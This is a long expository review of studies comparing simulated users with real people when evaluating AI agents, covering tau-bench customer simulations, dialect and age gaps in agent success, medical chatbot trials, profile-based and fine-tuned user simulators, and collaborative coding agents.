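The outcome score is 100 × (1 − ECE). The sixth score measures how closely a simulator's answers to the survey matched people's.

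| Part of the index | People compared with people | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 26.4 |
| Amount and timing of information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 67.1 | 71.2 |
| Questions, hedging and pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 45.3 | 48.9 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 91.9 |
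| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 61.7 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 was the best simulator, scoring 76.0. The three groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100.

The outcome score was largely unrelated to the other scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet forecast the agent's success as well as one group of people forecast another's, yet its overall index was the fourth lowest of the 31. GPT-5.1 had the most lifelike reactions to errors but one of the weaker outcome scores (82.8). These results again show the difference between behavioural and predictive fidelity. For a developer who wants to forecast success rates, the outcome score is a better guide than the index.

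### A customer who makes things easy

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. With the four models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour, it did worse than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the instructions, not to realism.

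Researchers think most simulators create an "easy mode" because they are forthcoming and forgiving. In one shop task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer returning an air purifier. The person gave a name and postcode without writing a full sentence and needed eight messages to finish. GPT-4o wrote polite, complete sentences and needed three. In an airline task where the agent pulled up the wrong booking, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and moved on to another request. Of the messages people sent, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

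The evidence for the difference in style is good. Seshadri and colleagues also found it in a separate study, in which simulated customers used polite words in 39.2% of their messages and people used them in 19.9%. The evidence on reactions to mistakes is weaker, because the index counts emotional and accusing words anywhere in a conversation, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake, and the researchers chose the examples to illustrate the pattern.

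Nobody has shown how much of the 14-point difference in success comes from cooperation. Measuring that would require varying only the customer's cooperativeness. Simulated users also make mistakes that raise or lower the score. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the test in Southeast Asian languages, uses a language model to sort these mistakes into ones that helped the agent, such as revealing something the customer should have kept back, and ones that hindered it, such as giving wrong information.

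Real people tested only one agent, so the study can show that simulated scores are too high, but not whether simulation would rank two agents in the wrong order, as in the invented example of an assistant that asks questions and one that doesn't. The researchers repeated part of the work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, without real people, and the five simulators they tried ranked in much the same order of realism.

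### Satisfied people and failing grades

About 180 of the 495 human conversations received a failing grade, but in 70.6% of those, the person said the agent had succeeded. In the conversations that passed, people reported failure or only partial success 33% of the time. People were therefore about as likely to call the agent successful after a failing grade as after a passing one.

The 33% may include correct refusals, because the survey's option for them begins with "No". When people said that company policy had prevented the task, the agent had passed 81% of the time. Removing these cases would make the grade look more sensible, but it wouldn't explain why some people were satisfied when the agent got a failing grade.

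Some of those people were probably wrong. Customers can't see the database, so if the agent sends a refund to the wrong card and says it is done, they leave satisfied because they don't yet know about the error. Others may have departed from their instructions, perhaps by choosing another payment method, and the software would fail the agent even though it did exactly what they asked. Seshadri and colleagues traced by hand the causes of 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer alone caused 62% of the failures with people, compared with 40% of those with simulated customers. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on misunderstandings.

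A simulated customer's opinion of an agent may not match a real person's. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined in detail as the customer, rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale. It was also more willing than people were to use the agent again, but slightly less likely to rate the task as successful.

### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and first changed only the simulated customer. Across the 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of simulator moved the score by almost 9 points, enough to make one agent look better than another if two laboratories used different simulators. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by 1 to 4 points,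 so the difference between the highest and lowest scores is probably real. *τ*-bench may have been in Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of that from the model's greater ability.

People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. Eight of the nine groups had about 40 people and the other had 22, and each person did four tasks. The agent's success rate averaged 45.2% with American participants, compared with 50% with simulated customers. The gaps at each level of difficulty were much larger, but they partly cancelled out in the average. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans.

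### Did simulation really underestimate the agent on hard tasks?

The 30.8% seems to contradict the finding that simulated customers make an agent's job easier. Part of the conflict comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose their tasks. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Because a success rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, simulation could only match or underestimate the success rate with people in the hardest group, and could only match or overestimate it in the easiest.

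Chance makes this worse. If an agent succeeds on a task 30% of the time with any customer, real or simulated, it still has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing all five simulated runs, which would put the task in the hardest group. The agent would still succeed 30% of the time with real people, so a perfect simulator would look 30 points too pessimistic on that task. The groups do seem unstable, since 11 of the 18 tasks changed group when the researchers reran the simulation with a sentence asking the customer to be less polite.

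Rerunning the same simulator on the same tasks would show how much of the underestimate is real. The overestimate on the 60% tasks is harder to explain by chance, because chance would pull their scores towards the human average of 45.2%, and 39.0% is below it. But this group contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the overestimate.

The two studies' overall results agree more closely than their results on hard tasks do. In the first study, most simulators overstated the agent's success, and in the second, the simulator overstated its success with Americans by 5 points. The sizes of these errors can't be compared directly, because the agents differed and the second study used equal numbers of tasks at every level of difficulty.

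### Dialect and age

That 5-point average does not show the large difference the study found between White Americans who speak Standard American English and Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

| Age | Success with Standard American English speakers | Success with AAVE speakers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8 points |
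| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12 points |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 19 points |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11 points |

The simulated average of 50% is almost exactly right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. At each level of difficulty, the error averaged 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers. The difference in success remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, task difficulty and experience with AI. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, so the 19-point difference is the least certain.

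The study can't establish whether dialect itself caused the failures, because race and dialect were perfectly correlated across the two groups, and the researchers classified people by the English they said they used every day, not by what they typed. However, the agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with the other group, which could mean that it misread AAVE speakers' requests more often.

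Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Simulated customers had an average error of 18.9 points for Indian participants, the same as for young AAVE speakers.

### Telling the simulated customer to be difficult

Developers could prompt overly helpful simulated customers to be less helpful. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks with a new prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

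| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Expected calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

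The simulated customer became less polite and held back a little more, as instructed. It also became too uncertain, and it used half as many emotional words even though it had been told to show frustration. The overall index dropped, and forecasts of the agent's success got worse. The test used only one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might work, but correcting one habit can disturb others.

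Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Asking the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the average error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indians, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya.

Other teams have deliberately simulated difficult customers. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated users that don't cooperate, and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) gives its customers a range of emotions. Such tests can show whether an agent copes with difficult customers, but forecasting its success rate also requires data on how often and in what ways real customers are difficult.

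### Paid role-play and faulty tasks

Both studies used participants acting out invented goals, not real customers. A participant told that Liam wants the same luggage set in red can forget the colour, but a real Liam wouldn't. Some of the failures caused by "the customer" are therefore probably role-play mistakes, and success with real customers could be higher than 63.6% or 45.2%. But real customers may also arrive angry, with no written list of what they want, and may give up halfway through, which would lower success. Nobody can tell from these studies which effect is larger.

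Zhou and colleagues also kept only the conversations in which a language model judged that the person had followed the instructions and answered the survey seriously. One of the researchers checked 51 conversations by hand and found 40 good ones, 6 of which the model had rejected. If the model tended to reject people who strayed from the script, the remaining participants were more orderly than real customers.

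An agent can pass some *τ*-bench tasks by doing nothing. Some airline customers ask for things that policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. Its airline score is higher than the 35.2% that GPT-4o achieved in 2024 and the 30.0% that *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports for GPT-5 in its own set-up.

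Faulty tasks can also make good agents fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read records of the airline conversations and concluded that task errors and ambiguities caused pass^5 to understate the ability of leading agents by nearly 50%. *ReIn* (2026) also found unreliable answer keys and used only a hand-picked subset of tasks. For the 2025 successor, *τ²-Bench*, reviewers checked the tasks again and separated what each customer knows from what they don't. New tasks have similar problems, and reviewers of *τ-Emotion-Bench* had to correct 101 of 580 tasks before including them.

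Zhou and colleagues point out that their real and simulated customers faced the same tasks, so any faults in the tasks affected both. But the comparison is fair only if the faults affected both equally. Yao and colleagues had refined the instructions by running them with language models, and an instruction that every language model interprets the same way may still confuse a person. In that case, some of the gap between people and simulators would come from the wording of the tasks.

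### Old and new simulators

The second study used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent, and its newest simulated customers were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The first study covered later models, including GPT-5.2 as the agent and GPT-5.1, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as customers. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact gaps may have changed.

More capable models don't necessarily simulate customers better. The index rose in OpenAI's line, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 71.2 for GPT-4o and 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but in Google's it fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4 scored lower than the smaller and older Claude 3 Haiku. Companies train these models mainly to be helpful, thorough and polite assistants, and those are roughly the traits that made the simulated customers unrealistic.

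### Medical advice from a chatbot

A patient is harder to simulate than a customer like Mei Davis, who knows that she wants to return a bottle, because someone with a sudden headache may not know which symptoms are worth mentioning. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom who had to decide what to do about an illness described to them.

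Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each person did up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

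The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did just as well at picking the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users.

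The table shows that the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when working alone, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. One reason is that people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the person never mentioned any further symptoms. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

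The second loss happened when people chose their answers after the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them relevant. People then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant ones.

The drop from 95% to under 35% may slightly overstate the loss in accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that lists many conditions has more chances to be right than a person who names one. The comparison with the control group doesn't depend on the models' own lists, and it shows no benefit from using a model.

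### What exams and simulated patients predicted

Developers often test medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. On some topics, a model scored over 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. Across scenarios, the exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. This isn't surprising, because an exam question states the symptoms clearly and the candidate never has to ask for them.

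GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge and had ten conversations about every scenario with each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, better than real people on both questions. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten patients chose the right level of care or none did.

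To test whether simulated patients at least found the same scenarios difficult as people did, the researchers fitted straight lines predicting people's scores from simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people also scored 10 points higher. The slopes for the three models were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the level of care, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions.

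The slopes for level of care are not as bad as they look, because a slope can be low even when simulated and real scores put the scenarios in the same order. For example, if simulated scores rise from 0% to 100% while people's scores rise only from 30% to 60%, the slope is 0.3. Each slope is also based on only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are about as large as the slopes themselves. The results for naming conditions are worse, because a slope near zero means that the simulated scores did not help predict which scenarios people would struggle with.

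These results come from written scenarios and models available in 2024. Participants weren't in pain or frightened, and a real patient can answer a follow-up question that the scenario doesn't cover. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, might reduce the first loss. Reducing the second would probably require clearer advice about which of the model's suggestions to act on.

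## Simulated users built from records of real conversations

On *τ*-bench, telling a simulated customer to be difficult changed some of its behavior but made its forecasts worse. Several teams have instead built simulated users from records of what people typed to real chatbots. Some turn the records into written profiles for a language model to follow, and others use them to train a model that only plays the user.

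### Why a good assistant plays a poor customer

A language model trained to be polite and thorough goes along with people, but a customer has to insist on what they want and may leave if they don't get it.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this difference directly. In one test, a simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in role only 39% of the time. Otherwise, it reverted to the assistant's role and tried to answer its own question. In another test, the user asks who sang a song, and the assistant can't answer and suggests exploring unusual musical instruments instead. GPT-4o stuck to its original question 71% of the time.

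GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation where the real person had, so it can't convincingly simulate an impatient customer. It scored 1.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and premature endings.

The results of Naous and colleagues support the claim that a better assistant is not reliably a better simulated user, which is weaker than their own conclusion that better assistants make worse simulated users. They compared GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini, and a larger Llama model with a smaller one, on six measures. In their table, the larger model did better on three measures in each pair, although two of the larger Llama's wins were negligible. (The paper's text credits the larger models with only one and two wins.) GPT-4o was much worse than GPT-4o mini at staying in role, 39% against 80%, but its opening messages were more varied. These mixed results fit the trend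 across model generations on *τ*-bench, which is also mixed.

### Profiles of students and writers

The smallest fix is to keep the same language model but give it a description of a real person. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants for *SimulatorArena*. People wanted help with a maths problem in 450 of them, and with writing an email, a story or a blog post in the other 459. They chose their own problem or topic, because assigned ones tend to produce shallow conversations. Afterwards they rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

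GPT-4o then extracted a profile from each conversation:

1. For maths, it listed the concepts needed to solve the problem and judged how well the person understood each one, from "knows well" to "not introduced". For documents, it recorded preferences such as tone and how to sign off.
2. It described how the person wrote and interacted, using a fixed list of traits such as grammar, message length and how they gave feedback. To find traits that matter for each task, the researchers had shown GPT-4o real conversations next to simulated ones and asked what set them apart.
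3. The simulated user received this description, but not the person's messages, and talked to an assistant.

A language model rated the assistant in each simulated conversation. The researchers sorted the conversations into 27 groups per task, by assistant and by difficulty or document type, and calculated the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings.

| | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
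|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human ratings, no profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Agreement with human ratings, best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Agreement when the model rates the real conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Words per message: real people | 16 | 33 |
| Words per message: no profile | 90 | 124 |
| Words per message: best profile | 24 | 58 |

The third row is a rough ceiling for the simulations, because it compares the model's ratings with people's on real conversations. Adding profiles closed most of the gap to that ceiling in maths and less than half of it in document writing. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a real one.

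A profile containing only the person's interaction style worked best for maths, while the full profile worked best for documents. Writing style alone had little effect on either task, so imitating someone's grammar seems to matter less than imitating when they ask for clarification or push back. Simulated users also imitated some of the grammar poorly. They kept using formal mathematical notation where the person had avoided it, and they made too few mistakes.

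These agreement figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers picked the best of several profile types using the same conversations they report results on. More importantly, they built each profile from the conversation the simulation was supposed to match. A student with a confusing tutor asks more questions, so "often asks for clarification" describes the tutor as well as the student. When the simulated student meets the same tutor, the profile already contains a hint about how the real conversation went.

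A developer testing a new assistant has no such hint. Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 assistants, at least half of which had no matching human ratings, and GPT-5 came first. On document writing, 17 of the 18 had interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10. An agreement of 0.70 across groups that include some much weaker assistants doesn't show that the simulation can rank assistants whose ratings are this close.

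### Turning a profile into instructions

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea on a larger scale in *RealUserSim*, building 7,275 profiles from about 14,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models. GPT-4o read each person's conversations and wrote up to 15 commands, normally with examples from that person's messages to show how strongly to follow them. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, with the example "hmm i think the older people". Many profiles also include an age, occupation or level of education that the person mentioned or GPT-4o guessed.

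To test the profiles, the researchers gave a simulated user the same goal as a real person in 600 conversations. A GPT-4o judge decided whether the two users matched on five aspects. The match rate rose from 24% without a profile to 45% with one. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time with or without a profile. The average for the other four aspects, which include pacing and emotional tone, rose from 7% to 33%.

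That is a large improvement, but two thirds of the comparisons on those aspects still failed. Some failures may be unavoidable, since one person's conversations on two different days might not match either. The study doesn't measure how often they would. The researchers removed examples taken from the conversation under test, but in 150 of the 600 cases the person had only that conversation, so the commands still came from it.

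### Exaggerated directions and their effect on scores

Many *τ*-bench tasks include instructions for how the simulated customer should behave. Zhu and colleagues found that models often exaggerate these instructions, a tendency they call *directive amplification*. When told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. With such instructions, GPT-5-mini's messages grew from 514 to 1,218 characters on average, and the share containing words of frustration rose from 2% to 17%, while GPT-4o's messages barely changed. The same task can therefore be harder or easier for the agent depending on which model plays the customer.

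The researchers used another language model to separate the facts of each task from the directions about behaviour. They then tested GPT-4.1 as the agent with six models as the customer, under three sets of instructions. They assigned the profiles at random and averaged the results over three runs.

| Instructions to the simulated customer | Airline success | Shop success |
|---|---|---|
| Original task, including directions about behaviour | 48.7% | 61.4% |
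| Facts of the task only | 48.3% | 68.4% |
| Facts of the task and a real person's profile | 45.1% | 64.9% |

Removing the directions raised the agent's success in the shop with all six models. Adding profiles then lowered average success by a little over 3 points in each business. Zhu and colleagues call this drop realistic friction, but the evidence for that is weak. Pairing the profiles with different tasks changed a model's airline score by 8.0 points on average and its shop score by 5.9, both more than the average drop. The effect of adding profiles also ranged from a 15.5-point drop to a 7.3-point rise, so with only six models the average drop could easily be due to chance.

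The largest drop is also hard to attribute to profiles, because it occurred in the shop with gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers say ignores the instructions that contain the profile. Without that model, the average effect shrinks to about 1 point in the shop but grows to about 5 in the airline.

Individual conversations show how a profile can make a task harder. One terse customer asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed" without naming the two she meant, and the agent cancelled four. This might happen to a real agent. Another customer, with a hesitant profile, was supposed to refuse a cancellation and keep asking for a refund, but agreed to the cancellation at once. The simulated customer failed to pursue its own goal because the prompt gave the profile's style the highest priority. A real hesitant customer who wanted a refund might still have kept asking for it.

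The agent's score in these *τ*-bench runs depends on how the simulated customer writes. Because no real customers took part, the runs do not show which of the three rows in the table is closest to real use.

### Training a model on the human side

Naous and colleagues trained a model from the start to act as a user, rather than giving an assistant a description of one. They had GPT-4o summarise what the person wanted in each of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. Their model, UserLM-8b, learned to predict the person's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a stop signal where the person had left. This is behaviour cloning, as in Overcooked, but with messages instead of moves.

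The simulated user needed a summary of its goal so that a developer could steer it towards a task, but the summary had to be vague because the model just repeats a complete one. The team also got better results by starting from a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained as an assistant.

UserLM-8b stayed in role 94% of the time and kept to its original question 95% of the time. It scored 64 out of 100 on ending conversations. When GPT-4o was the assistant on 65 maths and coding tasks, its success rate was 74.6% with GPT-4o simulating the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b simulating the user.

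Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. They may be right, but nobody gave the same tasks to real people. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in each task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and an assistant can't solve a maths problem if the user leaves out a number. UserLM-8b also added demands that weren't in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, far more often than GPT-4o did. Real people also leave out information and add demands, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do so as often as UserLM-8b.

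Suh and colleagues provide stronger evidence. In their study, real people preferred the assistant trained with a user model fine-tuned on WildChat to the one trained with a role-playing model. On WildBench, a set of difficult tasks from WildChat users, giving the role-playing model real opening messages or varied personalities narrowed the gap between the two assistants but didn't close it. The advantage there was largest in creative writing and absent in maths and coding, where the answer depends less on adapting to the user.

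Increasing the size of the fine-tuned simulated user from 7 to 32 billion parameters also raised the resulting assistant's win rate over the untrained original, from 68% to 75%. With role-playing users, switching to a newer and larger model raised the win rate only from 61% to 63%. WildBench probably gives the fine-tuned users some advantage, since its tasks come from the same source as their training data, but the 283 people in the user study weren't part of that source.

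*MIMESIS* (2026) combines these approaches by training a simulated user on human conversations and then rewarding it for 13 realistic behaviours at suitable moments. Assistants trained with this simulated user did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, across eight environments and with nine user models not used in their training. All nine were also simulated, so the results don't yet show that the improvement transfers to people.

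*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that trained simulators often behave more like people than prompted ones, but are harder to adapt to a new kind of user or a new assistant. For example, a developer who wants to know how an agent handles a nervous first-time flyer can describe that passenger in a prompt, whereas a simulator trained on records may need conversations with such people.

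### Meeting an agent that isn't in the records

Recorded conversations show how people treated one particular assistant, but developers mostly use simulated users to test a different one. If the recorded assistant was good, a simulated user could match the records perfectly without having learned how people behave with a bad one.

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, designed a dataset to expose this problem. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes with a chatbot and collected 4,146 conversations. About 80% of the tasks went to a helpful recommender and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, repeated questions the shopper had already answered, offered irrelevant fun facts and had a worse product search. Shoppers reported more frustration with the bad recommender (a rate of 0.16, against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23, against 0.38).

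These two groups make a *counterfactual check* possible:

1. Build a simulated shopper using only conversations with the good recommender.
2. Let it shop with the bad recommender, which it has never encountered.
3. Compare its behaviour with that of the real people who used the bad recommender.

The team tested three simulated shoppers. The first had only a written prompt, which allowed it to get annoyed and leave. The second was also given the three most similar real conversations before each message. The third was a model fine-tuned on the real conversations. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

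| Distance from real shoppers with the bad recommender | Prompt only | With similar conversations | Fine-tuned | For comparison: two groups of people with the good recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Number of words | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Turns with a question | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
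| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The prompted shopper failed, differing significantly from people on all 11 behaviours that the researchers measured. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a Google Research post also titled *ConvApparel*, describe it as unnaturally polite and patient. The other two became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. The fine-tuned shopper was statistically indistinguishable from people on five behaviours, and the one with similar conversations on three. Both differed significantly from people in the length of their conversations.

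According to the paper's text, the shopper with similar conversations was closer to people than the fine-tuned one on eight of the 11 behaviours, but the paper's table shows the reverse. A version fine-tuned on conversations with both recommenders was further from people on eight behaviours than the version trained without conversations with the bad one. More relevant data should have helped, so differences between training runs may explain some of these results.

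The check also covers only one kind of bad agent behavior, and an agent that talks too much or acts without asking might provoke different reactions. The researchers also tested the reverse direction, from bad to good, with the simulated shopper given similar conversations, and it again did better than the prompted one. Both tests involve shopping for clothes, where the worst outcome is an unwanted purchase.

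Frustration is particularly hard to compare because simulated shoppers have no feelings to report, so a language model had to estimate it from the text. Its estimates agreed only weakly with what real shoppers said they had felt (Kendall's *τ* = 0.17), and human readers did no better (0.12). The simulated shoppers may therefore have learned to look frustrated to an observer, while many frustrated people don't show it.

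### Sounding human and reacting like a human

Simulated users that seem equally artificial can still differ in how they react, so how human one sounds may be a poor guide to how realistically it behaves. Meshi and colleagues trained a program to tell real shoppers from simulated ones, and it gave all three kinds of simulated shopper an average score of 0.004 out of 1 for seeming human. Even a simple program based on single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Yet the three kinds reacted very differently to the bad recommender.

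The score also depends on which simulated users the detector was trained on. A detector trained only with prompted shoppers classified 96% of the fine-tuned shopper's conversations as human. A high score for sounding human may just mean that the detector wasn't trained on that kind of simulated user.

The weak effect of writing style in Dou and colleagues' study supports the same distinction. Meshi and colleagues also cite Bernard and Balog's finding that the simulated user most similar to people isn't necessarily the best at predicting how well a system performs. Style can still matter when it changes what the agent does, as with the terse customer whose bookings the agent cancelled. A developer needs to copy the habits that affect the agent's decisions, but the records alone don't show which habits those are.

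### People missing from the records

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) explains that WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT models to people who agreed to share their conversations. The dataset therefore includes only people who wanted to use a chatbot and accepted those terms. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that heavy users make up a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs. *ShareChat* (2025) has a different bias because it uses conversations that people published through public links, and they probably chose ones they considered valuable or suitable for others to see.

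Zhu and colleagues' profiles also include only 38 people identified as 55 or over, compared with 1,385 identified as under 25. These labels are uncertain, because the software's age estimates were right only 56% of the time in a check. So few profiles of older people are unlikely to represent older speakers of African American Vernacular English well, and the agent did worst with this group on *τ*-bench.

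WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. A family or an office can share one address, so a single user in the records may be several people with different habits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* describes this method as much less reliable than the account logins and cookies used for Bing Copilot.

The records also go out of date. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) notes that logs reflect the version of the system in use when researchers collected them. Suh and colleagues' training data came from people using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Someone who learned to write long, careful prompts for those models may now type half a sentence and expect the assistant to infer the rest. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) likewise warns that WildChat's patterns may reflect which models were available and when the data was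 collected.

Researchers can make the selection bias worse when they clean the data. Zhu and colleagues kept only English conversations with at least three substantial exchanges, and chose their test conversations partly for how engaged the user was. Someone who left after one useless answer would not appear in their profiles, although developers need to simulate such impatient customers. A company that replaces its telephone line with an agent will also have to serve people who have always avoided chatbots, and chatbot records can't show how those people would behave.

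## Coding and writing assistants tested with people at work

Much of what matters to a programmer never appears in chat records. It depends on the existing code, the team's unwritten habits, and the colleague who has to approve each change. Standard tests of coding agents also leave out the programmer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this omission now limits how useful the research is.

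### The argument for putting people back

Researchers usually give a coding agent a self-contained task, check whether its code passes a set of tests, and build harder tasks when scores rise. According to Wang and colleagues, older agents often couldn't write correct code, but newer ones usually produce plausible code. Users now struggle more with explaining what they want, checking what they get and redirecting the agent. Wang and colleagues also predict that agents trained to work alone won't become good collaborators as a side effect.

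Wang and colleagues cite evidence from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems, where agents' solutions are consistently longer than the reference solutions and so give reviewers more to read. They also cite surveys in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools, nearly half of those users didn't trust the output, and two thirds said that half-finished solutions left them with more debugging. These figures show that users have trouble, but not that communication has overtaken ability as the main cause, because a half-finished solution is also a failure to do the task.

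The paper proposes measuring four things:

- *Task alignment* is how closely the agent's understanding of the task matches what the user meant.
- *Steerability* is how closely the agent's behaviour after an intervention matches the change the user wanted.
- *Verifiability* is how often the user's judgement of the output agrees with the truth.
- *Adaptability* is how much the agent improves with experience of a user or project.

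The third measure can give an agent a high score for verifiability even when its user verifies nothing. If the agent's code is correct 95% of the time and the user approves all of it unread, her judgement is still right 95% of the time.

To collect data, Wang and colleagues suggest building simulated programmers from GitHub histories and recorded sessions with agents, and offering tools that gather it while people do their normal work. They also want agents to present results in a form that suits the task, such as a web page preview instead of a list of code changes.

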